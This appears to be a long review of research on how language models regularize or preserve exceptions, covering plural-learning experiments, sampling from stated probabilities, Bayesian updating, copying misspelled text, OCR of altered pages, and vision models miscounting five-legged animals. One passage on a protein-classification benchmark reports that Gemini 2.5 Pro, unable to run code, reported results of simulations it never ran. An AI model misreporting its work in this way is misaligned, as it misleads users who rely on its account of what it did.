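A large enough difference in usefulness can outweigh typicality bias. For 71 to become the more probable answer, its usefulness must exceed that of 17 by about 1.6β without the bias and 3.2β with it. Raters who check every value against the record could prefer 71 by that much, but raters who judge only how a summary reads might not. The bias is therefore a more natural explanation for a bland summary than for a miscopied number.

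*Verbalized Sampling* also finds that prompting models for several answers along with their probabilities restored about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. The models had kept information that their ordinary answers left out, just as the people could still estimate proportions they no longer reproduced.

Raters' tastes may not be the whole cause. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that the penalty itself makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. Researchers also disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding by Liu that training on example answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison by Karouzos and colleagues in which some models lost the most diversity during training on examples.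 They also mention that Kirk and colleagues found a clear loss in summarization but no meaningful difference in instruction following, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

### A habit of repairing mistakes

Most people who paste a misspelled paragraph into a chatbot want it to understand the text anyway, and many want clean text back. Raters will presumably reward a model that reads "Fance" as "France" without comment. A model could learn from this to repair whatever looks wrong, even in tasks where the user needs the original.

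This explanation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. The comparison of equally correct answers can't test this explanation because it excludes differences in correctness by design. Post-training evidently doesn't make repair unavoidable, since Gemini-3-Flash rewrote none of Lee and colleagues' altered words.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different errors, and different ways to reduce them.

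| Explanation | Likely error when a cell reads 71 | What should change the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about slips | 17 | How easily a slip could have produced the value |
| Underestimated tails | Garbled text, such as 7l1 | More training data |
| Typicality bias | A familiar phrase, such as "all readings were normal" | Preference training, and how carefully raters checked the answers |
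| Habit of repair | 17, perhaps with a note | An instruction to copy mistakes exactly |

Decoding can strengthen any of these tendencies. If researchers sample many reports from a model and 71 appears in some of them, the model still gives 71 some probability, and greedy decoding may be removing it.

A second exception would help test whether models reason about typing errors. Suppose a true 94 is as rare as a true 71, but the clerk types 94 instead of 17 only once in 100,000 times. A cell that reads 94 then has a 99% chance of being right. A reporter who infers the true value should keep the 94 and change the 71, whereas one who prefers common values should change both.

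Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would further separate the causes. Inferring that a value is a slip and underestimating how often rare values occur should already affect the base model, while typicality bias and a habit of repairing errors should appear mainly after post-training. An instruction to reproduce every mistake should counteract a habit of repair more than it counteracts a model's uncertainty about what it has read. Researchers can also examine a model layer by layer to check whether it had registered the 71 before it wrote 17.

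## Do language models regularize a pattern they have just learned?

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) repeated Schuler and colleagues' experiment with two OpenAI models: GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. In the experiment, four or six of nine invented nouns were exceptions to the plural ending "ka".

Ma and Xu replaced the original pictures with 13 short stories about people counting and sharing things. In one of them, Peter buys six "mawgka" and finds only five in the pack. Each noun appeared as often as in the original experiment, from 24 times for "mawg" to four times for the rarest. The models read all the stories in the prompt and then filled in the plurals of six new nouns. Each model did this 15 times per condition, five times for each of three random story orders.

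| | "ka" with four exceptions | "ka" with six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals in the input | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |
| Adults | 65.0% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |

On average, o3-mini used "ka" about as often as it had appeared in the stories. GPT-4o used it much less, and its rates are low even compared with the share of nouns that took "ka", which was 56% in the first condition and 33% in the second. Neither model showed a general bias toward the rule. Only the children with four exceptions clearly used "ka" more often than they had heard it.

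However, o3-mini matched the frequencies on average across runs, but often not within a single run. Some runs used "ka" for every new noun, which removed all the variation, and others used it rarely or never. This matters for reporting because someone who asks a model for one report gets the output of only one run.

Ma and Xu also asked the models how they had chosen their answers. When the rule had four exceptions, o3-mini named "ka" as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs, and when it had six, o3-mini did so in 7. GPT-4o never did, so its rates may be low because it missed the rule and therefore couldn't apply it too widely.

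This is a small test of two old models. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0, so its five runs of each story order may have been nearly identical. More importantly, Ma and Xu asked only for the plurals of new nouns, not those of the four or six exceptions, so the test doesn't show how many exceptions the models remembered.

In another of Ma and Xu's experiments, the models generalized too little, the opposite of the error a child makes by saying "holded". They read 24 sentences of an invented language and then judged 96 more, half of which were grammatical. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences and o3-mini almost none. In many runs, o3-mini wrote that it had compared each sentence with the examples and rejected any that differed.

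### Exceptions in training data

Models might treat exceptions differently when they learn them through training rather than from a prompt. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) tested whether Yang's threshold for exceptions applies to BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from about as much language as a child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences that listed three random words and then repeated them in a different order. The rule swapped the first two words, and the exceptions swapped the last two.

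The more exceptions there were, the less reliably the models preferred the rule to an order they had never seen. The decline was gradual, with no significant jump at Yang's threshold, and accuracy was often high well beyond it. Infants do seem to have a threshold. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which 14-month-olds learned a similar rule when 5 of 16 sentences were exceptions but not when 6 were. Yang's formula gives a limit of 5.77.

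Friedman and colleagues conclude that BabyBERTa does not regularize as children do. Their evidence against a threshold is good, but their test would give the same result for frequency matching and regularization. In a second experiment, they trained models on strings of 16 digits, most of which began with 1. They counted how often a model assigned a higher probability to a string starting with 1 than to the same string starting with 0. A model that had learned that exactly 70% of strings begin with 1 would give the string with the 1 a higher probability every time, and so would a model that had regularized the pattern to 100%.

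In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues trained small models on samples from known distributions over the numbers up to two million, written out in words, and compared the learned probabilities with the true ones. The models reproduced several distributions closely, including one in which the probabilities rose and fell every ten numbers. The last word of a number ("two" in "thirty two") shows where it falls in that cycle. When the probabilities depended on whether a number was divisible by 3, which the words don't show, the models learned an approximation that missed the difference between multiples of 3 and other numbers.

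Language models seem to keep an irregularity more easily when something visible predicts it. This resembles the finding that adults can learn rare determiners if each always goes with the same noun.

A network can also partly unlearn an exception during training and then relearn it. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a wave-shaped curve, a task that involves no language. In one region, which contained about 15% of the training points, the correct values were 0.8 higher than the wave. The network first learned an offset of about 0.65. The offset then fell to 0.43 while the network's fit to the rest of the curve kept improving, and finally recovered to nearly 0.8.

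The relapse was deepest, at about 0.5, when exceptions made up only 2.5% of the data, and it almost vanished when they made up 40%. It also depended on the rule. For one of the three other curves Sabatelli tried, the network learned the exceptions with almost no relapse. The network had 1,200 passes over its data to recover. A language model may see a rare fact only a few times, so a similar relapse might last longer, but this network is too small to support that inference.

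Fully trained models can evidently learn both rules and exceptions. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a language model that forms "jumped" by rule and has also memorized "went". But models may not extend irregular patterns to new words as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained models on Spanish verbs such as "poner", whose forms include the irregular "pongo" and "pongas". The models learned the pattern, but none handled made-up verbs the way native speakers had.

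Regularization during training could be useful. *Shape of Thought* (2025) compares models that learn from flawed examples of reasoning with children like Simon, whose signing was more regular than his parents'. It hypothesizes that the models' priors may help them filter out the flaws.

### Data that contradict expectations

Sometimes all the data in a prompt conflict with what a model learned in training. Researchers create this conflict by flipping labels, for example by marking every favorable film review "negative" and every unfavorable one "positive". A model that follows the examples should label the next favorable review "negative".

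Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tried this with base models saved at many points during training. On one set of film reviews, the small models consistently kept to the usual meanings of the labels, while the large ones often followed the examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models gave the flipped label 51.6% of the time on one set of reviews and 52.6% on another, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

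However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even small models, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on some tasks. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. A model reporting one surprising reading has far less evidence against its expectations than a model given a prompt full of flipped labels.

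Wen and colleagues also tested models on exceptions to a pattern set up in the prompt. They gave models a series of sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the series answers 4 instead of 8. In another test, every example had the same answer, such as 83, but the last question had a different one. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo3, an open model, tended strongly to continue the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version gave the correct answer more often.

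But the larger model's scores were erratic. On the test with rising answers, it scored 81% after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks were stable. Averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but didn't remove them. A good result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if the two look equally capable.

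This is a fairly pure case of regularization, because a wrong answer of 4 or 83 comes from the surrounding pattern. But these models had not gone through post-training, and they had to calculate the exceptional answer, whereas a model that copies a reading already has the answer in its prompt.

### Reproducing a proportion

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times in separate calls. When the stated probability was 49%, the models answered "0" nearly every time. All eight models switched abruptly from "0" to "1" at about 50%. Raising the temperature of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 had essentially no effect.

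The same thing happened when the models had to infer the proportion from data. Yang and Zhang described a short piece of genetic sequence, called a read, that matched genes A and B equally well. Of the earlier reads, 1,000 had matched only A and 1,500 only B. All five models calculated that they should choose A 40% of the time, but they almost always chose B.

Suppose a laboratory used such a model to assign 1,000 ambiguous reads, each in a separate call. If the model assigned them all to B, the totals would be 1,000 for A and 2,500 for B, and A's share would fall from 40% to 29%. Checking the assignments one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each read matches B.

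Asking for ten answers in one call brings the average closer to the target, because the models adjust later answers to balance earlier ones. But the number of "1"s then varies too little from call to call. With a target of 15%, independent draws would produce exactly one "1" in about 35% of calls and three or more in 18%. The average was about right, but most of the models produced exactly one "1" far more often than independent draws would.

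Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, traced part of the problem to post-training. They asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning, and examined the probability of each answer. Two post-trained models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B-Think, put 66% and 69% of their probability on a single digit. Neither model's base version gave any digit more than 14%.

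Larger and more advanced models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, also failed to sample correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced fairly evenly distributed digits when the prompt listed all its earlier draws, so some of the failure comes from answering each call without a record of the others. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a prompting method that has the model calculate each draw in several steps. The method came closest to the target in 24 of 25 conditions.

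Few reports require a model to draw at random. A model that finds a share of 40% in a table can write "40%". The failure matters when a model fills in missing values, simulates data or sorts ambiguous cases, because it may give every case the most common value.

### How much weight does an exception get?

A reporter may also have to judge how far to trust an odd value. Under the assumptions about the clerk who sometimes types 71 instead of 17, a recorded 71 had a 17% chance of being right by Bayes' rule. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models can do such calculations. They made up eight classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. The prompt contained the prior probability of each class and the exact rules linking classes to results. After each experiment, the model had to state the probability of every class.

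Filbry and colleagues measured the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(θ) · log [p(θ) / q(θ)]

where θ runs over the classes. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right. They chose this form because it penalizes a model heavily for dismissing a possibility too early. If 71 has a 17% chance of being right, a model that gives it 1% has a divergence of 0.47 bits, while one that gives it 33% has a divergence of only 0.10.

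None of the five models was accurate without reasoning. The newer ones often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. These errors could give an exception too little or too much weight, so they aren't a consistent bias against exceptions. With reasoning turned on, the three newer models came close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

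A harder version of the task required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but when it couldn't run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave nearly exact answers.

A modern model that reasons can therefore give an exception the right weight if it has the right numbers. But few spreadsheets include how often a clerk types 71 instead of 17, so the model usually has to estimate such figures itself. If it assumes that true 71s are ten times rarer than they are, the probability it gives that the 71 is real falls from 17% to 2%, even with perfect arithmetic. A faithful report would include the 71 at either probability.

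Models also start with their own expectations. Ranga and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, which found that models favored heads when predicting coin tosses. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) cites evidence that, with enough examples in the prompt, models update their estimate of a coin's bias roughly according to Bayes' rule. A long run of tosses can outweigh a mistaken prior, but one odd reading is usually not enough.

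Models may also treat similar exceptions differently from one conversation to the next. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events. When each question went to a separate chat, the answers contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios in almost every test. When the questions were asked in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that checks each record in a new call could therefore keep one odd value and dismiss another just like it.

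### Do larger models regularize less?

If people regularize because their memory is limited, smaller networks might regularize more than larger ones. In *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) tested this with pairs of networks that developed their own code. One network described a subject, a verb and an object in a message of up to six letters, and the other had to work out the meaning. Conklin scored how much each code varied. A perfectly regular code, in which each meaning always has the same letters in the same positions, scores close to 0, and a random code scores close to 1.

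Small networks (250 units per hidden layer) scored 0.50, medium ones (500 units) scored 0.56 and large ones (800 units) scored 0.69. The large networks' codes were significantly more variable than those of the other two. All three sizes were about 97.5% accurate on new messages of the usual kind, so the small networks' more regular codes did not make them more accurate on these messages.

These results fit the memory explanation, but they concern codes that the networks invented. The networks had no irregular data to preserve, so the experiment can't show that smaller models erase more exceptions.

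Conklin found the opposite pattern in the numbers that language models use internally to represent text. Among models with up to 12 billion parameters, larger ones represented words in context more regularly. Conklin suggests that a larger model can spread information over more dimensions and keep each one simpler, much as Morse code needs only dots and dashes because its messages can be long. Regular representations don't imply regularized output, since a model can also represent an exception in a regular way.

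Tests of what models write have mixed results. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, larger models more often followed flipped labels and were less likely to continue a misleading pattern, though they still continued it on harder tasks. Larger models still failed to sample from a stated distribution. In Filbry and colleagues' protein task, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, fell well short of the exact calculation's success rate without reasoning, but the same model matched that rate when it used reasoning.

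## Do models copy irregular text and describe irregular pictures as they are?

Copying is the simplest kind of report because the right answer is already in the prompt. A copying test can therefore show whether a model replaces an odd item even when nothing in the task calls for a change.

Early language models did not always copy irregular text exactly. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. In one winning task, Resisting Correction, the prompt tells the model to repeat its input and shows a few correctly copied sentences. It then gives a sentence with a small flaw, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions," and the start of the copy, up to the misspelled word. The researchers compare the probabilities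 that the model gives to "prios" and "priors" as the next word.

Small models usually kept the mistake, and larger ones corrected it more often. This shift with size was steeper in two series of models that had gone through post-training, even though the instruction was to repeat the input. This is some evidence that post-training makes models tend to correct mistakes. However, one of the two series was designed for dialogue prompts, which McKenzie and colleagues did not use, and this may have affected its scores. The task also offers only two answers, so it counts every failure as a correction and cannot record a garbled word.

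*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that this trend reversed in sufficiently large models on six of the eleven winning tasks. On Resisting Correction, several model families showed signs of this reversal, but only DeepMind's Chinchilla was more accurate at its largest size than at its smallest.

*When Copying Is Hard* (2026) reports that current models often fail to reproduce a long passage exactly, even when it is in the prompt. These failures aren't necessarily regularization. A model that copies each token correctly 99.99% of the time has only a 37% chance of copying 10,000 tokens without a mistake, whether or not its mistakes make the text more regular.

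*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) lists several causes of copying errors besides a bias toward expected values. Training minimizes the average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that a long output will be free of errors. In a long text, many early tokens can lose nearly all their influence on the next token the model generates. Post-training also rewards concise answers, so a model may summarize or restructure a long list that it should copy.

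A copying test can distinguish these errors from regularization only if the text contains something irregular. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) includes such a test, in which the model must copy a repeating sequence with some corruption in it. The model has regularized the sequence if it restores the repetition, but not if it loses its place.

Some copying errors seem to arise when the model chooses its words, even though it still has access to the source. *When Copying Is Hard* introduces CopyGen, a method that made exact copies more frequent across several models and tasks without changing the models' weights. CopyGen detects when the model should be copying, proposes a passage from the source and checks it token by token, adjusting the probabilities of tokens that continue the source.

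Models also differ widely in how well they produce flawed text on request. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that conflict with what they usually learn in post-training, and one category asks for deliberately flawed text. In English, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% in this category and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 14%. The version of Qwen that reasons before answering scored 47%. The category has only 43 English questions, and composing flawed text is a different task from copying it, but o3's score shows that a model can still write mistakes on request after post-training.

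### Altered words on a printed page

The most detailed evidence on rewriting comes from Lee and colleagues, who had 15 systems transcribe clean pages with about 5% of the characters altered. Their test set, FaithC4, has 500 pages in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. In the English pages, they scrambled the letters of words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), replaced them with random letters ("xkpmewqi"), or replaced them with letters of similar shape ("stsndord").

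The table gives results for scrambled English words. The last column multiplies the other two, so it is approximate.

| System | Scrambled words with any error | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Restored words as a share of all scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0.00% | 0% |
| docTR (traditional) | 0.80% | 0.00% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0% |
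| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

In their text, Lee and colleagues treat figures such as 27.35% as shares of all the scrambled words, but a model that gets 3% of those words wrong can't have rewritten 27% of them.

The two traditional readers never restored a scrambled word to the original, so poor reading can't explain why olmOCR-2-7B did so in more than half of its errors. The result for Gemini-3-Flash rests on only about a hundred errors on scrambled words, but a tendency as strong as olmOCR's would have shown up.

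The scrambled words also caused errors elsewhere on the page. An average English page had about 600 words, about 44 of them scrambled. Qwen3-VL-4B, an older relative of Qwen3.5-4B, got fewer than two of the 44 wrong and restored an original word on about half the pages. But it got about 16 of the untouched words wrong, compared with about two on a page with no scrambled words. Its error rate on untouched words was 7.3 times its rate on pages without scrambling. For Gemini-3-Flash, it was only 1.2 times as high.

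These errors on untouched words can't be corrections of altered words, though some may have replaced an unusual word with a more common one. Lee and colleagues suspect that these errors and rewriting share a cause, because models that rewrite more also tend to make more errors on untouched words. But the connection is loose. LightOnOCR-2-1B, a small model specialized in documents, restored the original in 54% of its errors on scrambled words, and its error rate on untouched words rose less than fivefold. Qwen3.5-4B restored the original half as often, but its rate rose sixfold. Checking only the irregular words in a model's transcription would therefore miss some errors.

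Sensitivity to the alterations did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In two families of Qwen models, the alterations added the fewest errors at 2 billion parameters. They added the most at 0.8 billion in one family and at 4 billion in the other. Traditional OCR software is not always the better choice. Tesseract got 40% of the words wrong on unaltered Korean pages, while Gemini-3-Flash got about 5% wrong.

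### Which words a model restores

Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment, and its rewriting rates differ from those in the table. They highlighted one random word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word. It restored the original for 4.9% of scrambled words, 6.0% of words with similar-looking letters and none of the random strings. These are shares of all the altered words. When the model transcribed whole pages, it restored only about 1.2% of scrambled words. Reading a single highlighted word seems to have been harder for it, since it read only 69% of the scrambled words exactly.

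We would expect this pattern if the model were inferring which word the writer meant. "Sdanartd" could be a misspelling of "standard", but "xkpmewqi" isn't a plausible misspelling of any word.

Word length also mattered. The model restored 8 to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of those with eight or more. Lee and colleagues describe this as a sharp cutoff. But the model restored only 20 words in total, two of them with seven letters. These are enough to show that it restores short words more often, but too few to show exactly at what length it stops.

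Lee and colleagues also compared the model's internal representation of the task when the highlighted word was altered with its representation when the word was intact. They did this at every fourth layer and at the last of the model's 36 layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was above 0.999 up to layer 12, but by the last layer it had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words and 0.32 for random strings.

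The researchers then sorted the scrambled words into quarters by their similarity in the last layer. Of the 20 words the model restored, 19 were in the quarter with the highest similarity, so it restored nearly one in five of the words in that quarter. Lee and colleagues give this rate as 4.66%, but that figure is a share of all the scrambled words. They conclude that the model rewrites a word when the alteration barely changes its representation.

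The similarity could also be a result of the rewriting, since the model is about to produce its answer in the last layer. If that answer will be "standard" whether the page has "standard" or "sdanartd", the two representations should be alike by then. Similarity in a middle layer would be better evidence about the cause.

Lee and colleagues also argue that the model detects the alterations before it rewrites them. In some layers, its attention to the highlighted word (the weight it gives to that part of the image) was about twice as high when the word was scrambled. But this is an average over all the scrambled words, most of which the model did not restore. Attention was slightly lower for the quarter of these words that included nearly all the restored ones, so the model may have detected those alterations less well.

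### Telling a model not to correct

In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues asked the models only for the document's text. In a later prompt, they warned two models about typos and scrambled words and told them to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared. They then measured how many percentage points each kind of alteration added to the word error rate.

| Model | Alteration | Added errors, usual prompt | Added errors, with the instruction |
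|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Scrambled | 2.04 | 1.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Similar letters | 2.05 | 1.33 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Random letters | 1.69 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Scrambled | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Similar letters | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Random letters | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The instruction reduced the added errors by roughly 30 to 50%, but it also made the models slightly worse on unaltered pages. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29 to 0.66%, so its total error rate on scrambled pages fell by only about a quarter, from 2.33 to 1.73%. Qwen3.5-4B's total error rate on scrambled pages fell by about a fifth.

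The instruction also reduced errors on pages of random strings by about a third. The model has no likely word to restore on those pages, so the improvement didn't come only from suppressing a habit of repairing text. The instruction may have made the models read more carefully in general. Lee and colleagues report only overall error rates for this test, so the effect on rewriting itself could be larger or smaller than the overall effect. Turning on the models' reasoning mode added little, and neither model reasoned about the transcription.

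Models can also fail on text they have no expectations about. Lee and colleagues asked models to find product codes such as B0CNSR37BD in 150 real documents. They scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both missed and false codes. Qwen3.5-4B scored 94% and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 35%. A random code has no usual value that a model could substitute for it, so this gap must come from other weaknesses, such as poor reading.

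Systems that transcribed the page and then passed the text to a language model scored a median of 93.5%, against 68.6% for models that worked directly from the image. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the two-step systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their language model, which is much more capable than the small models that worked alone.

### Five-legged dogs and blue bananas

Errors on altered pictures are far more common. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 68 mammals and 23 birds, then asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many legs each animal had. Only 2.12% of the answers were correct, and 94.14% of the wrong ones gave the usual number for the animal. Across seven kinds of picture, including logos (such as Adidas with a fourth stripe) and flags (such as one with a missing star),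 the models' average accuracy was 17.05%.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models on 554 pairs of pictures. In each pair, one picture was normal and the other showed something with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 pairs and also altered colors, materials and relations, in pictures such as blue bananas and mice hunting cats. The results below for both tests come from questions with four possible answers.

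| Pictures | Models | Correct on normal pictures | Correct on altered pictures | Wrong answers on altered pictures that gave the usual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | Five models from 2025 | 100% | 2.1% | 94% |
| Unusual numbers of parts | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 77% |
| Unusual numbers, properties or relations | GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 58.9% | 73% |
| Unusual numbers, properties or relations | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 81.7% | 58% |

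The newest commercial models in these tests are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both from mid-2026. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the 16 models on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but it got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Open models did best on the altered pictures, with 64.6% for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 62.1% for Qwen3.8-27B.

These models answered without reasoning first, which may explain only a small part of their low scores. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on in four open models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 3.8 percentage points on average. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on some of their questions rose to about 40% with longer reasoning, then declined as the reasoning grew longer still.

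The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. In most of the open model families in *CounterCount*, larger models were more accurate on altered pictures. But in two older families that Vo and colleagues tested, larger models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones.

### Can the models see the extra leg?

A model might answer "four" for a five-legged dog because it defaults to the usual number or because it fails to detect the fifth leg. The perfect scores on normal animals don't show which, since a model could answer "four" after recognizing a dog, without detecting its legs.

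People have little trouble with the pictures. In *CounterCount*, the majority answer of 25people who had passed a screening test was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures. A single person would probably do somewhat worse. A model could still be unable to make out details that are clear to people.

Vo and colleagues tested this more directly by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of the models' vision encoders, which turn images into numbers. The probe identified the leg counts with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was available to the rest of the model. But the test requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't run it on closed models such as o3. It also shows only that a classifier trained for this one purpose can find the information; the language model may not be able to.

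*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) found that two small Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals but nearly 100% on animal-counting questions designed to be free of bias. After training on simple computer-drawn animals with varying numbers of legs, they scored between 22% and 35% on the altered animals. The training helped much less with other objects. The models seem to have learned that leg counts can vary, since learning to see small details should have helped more broadly.

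Other results suggest that perception is part of the problem, and that the models' strong expectations partly hide how poorly they count. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, which made the familiar subjects harder to recognize. Across all seven kinds of picture, the share of answers that gave the usual value fell from 75.7% to 35.1%, but accuracy rose only from 17.1% to 38.1%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. So when the models stopped giving the usual answer, they gave a different wrong answer almost as often as the right one.

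Counting ability also mattered in *CounterCount*. Accuracy on altered pictures was 69% with two parts to count, but only 20% with seven or more. Accuracy on normal pictures did not fall in this way, presumably because the models could answer from memory.

Alzahrani and colleagues tried three ways of making models rely more on the image. First, they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised average accuracy on altered pictures by 4.3 points. Second, they warned the models that some images had unrealistic counts and told them to count only what was visible, which also added 4.3 points. Third, in the 14 open models, they increased attention to the relevant parts of the image. This added 3.3 points, even though they chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

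All three changes helped, so the models had not been using everything they could see. But the gap between normal and altered pictures was 42 points, and none of the changes closed more than about a tenth of it. This is probably both because the models' expectations are very hard to override and because the models often can't make out the parts well enough to count them. How much each reason matters probably varies by model and picture.

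### Which way the errors fall

The direction of the errors is harder to interpret for counts than for scrambled words. A random misreading almost never produces the original word, but a model that miscounts five legs by one will say either four or six. If both were equally likely, half of the errors would match the usual number by chance, but 94% do. Even so, a model can easily miss a leg partly hidden behind another, which would also produce "four".

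*CounterCount* offers a better test because, when the usual and actual numbers are more than one apart, one of the wrong options lies between them. For an animal with four ears instead of two, the options are two, three, four and five, so a model that miscounts by one should choose three or five. Yet over the whole set, 77% of errors gave the usual number, while random choices among the wrong options would have given it a third of the time. The share was about the same when the models answered in their own words, so the list of options didn't cause it.

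The models wrongly gave the usual number for 39% of the altered pictures, but an unusual number for only about 8% of the normal ones.

The tendency varies with the model and the kind of picture. When the unusual feature was a color, material or other property, 77 to 97% of each model's errors in *CDH-Bench* matched the usual answer. When it was a count, 54% of GPT-5.4's errors and 43% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's did. Gemini's figure is not far above a third, and it is rough because the model made only 21 errors on these counts, but many of them look like ordinary miscounting.

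Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more accurate on yes-or-no questions about altered pictures (90.3%) than about normal ones (87.7%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious model may answer "no" more often when a question mentions something strange. This would help it on the altered pictures, where "no" was the correct answer to questions such as whether a mouth had two rows of teeth rather than three.

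Vo and colleagues also tested expectations that come from the picture itself, which is closer to having one odd reading in a column. They drew grids in which the number of dots or strokes in each cell followed a pattern, then changed one cell. The models were right about that cell 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers matched the pattern. But the changed cell differed from the pattern by only one mark, so random miscounts by one would match the pattern about half the time. Despite the low accuracy, the grids are therefore weak evidence that models change exceptions to fit a pattern they have just seen.

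Models were also more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. In *CounterCount*, they gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, such as an animal with three legs instead of four, and for 22 to 36% of those with parts added. A model that inspects photographs of machines might therefore overlook a missing bolt more often than an extra one.

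## What happens to exceptions when models summarize findings?

A model that summarizes a page has to leave most of it out, including some exceptions. Any omission is an error when a model copies a page, but omitting an exception from a summary is a fault only if that exception would change what the reader should conclude.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, apply this idea to financial documents: a summary fails if it leads to a different decision from the one the full document supports. The same criterion works for research findings, provided we know who is reading and what they have to decide. Here is an invented abstract:

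> We randomly assigned 600 adults with chronic migraine at eight clinics to a new drug or a placebo. After 12 weeks, headache days had fallen by at least half in 50% of patients on the drug and 30% of those on the placebo. Among the 120 patients over 65, the figure was 30% in both groups.

Suppose a summary correctly gives the 50% and the 30% but nothing else. Leaving out the number of clinics wouldn't affect anyone's treatment, but leaving out the result for patients over 65 might. If half of those older patients got the drug, the younger patients' response rates were 55% on the drug and 30% on the placebo. A doctor with a 40-year-old patient would expect a benefit of 20 percentage points from the summary and 25 from the abstract, and would probably prescribe the drug either way. A doctor with a 70-year-old patient would also expect 20 points from the summary, but the abstract shows no benefit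 for that patient's age group, so the omission could lead the doctor to prescribe a drug that doesn't help.

The result for older patients could be due to chance. With 60 of them in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's benefit runs from about −16 to +16 points. A summary can say that no benefit appeared among the 120 patients over 65, but it shouldn't claim that the drug fails in older people.

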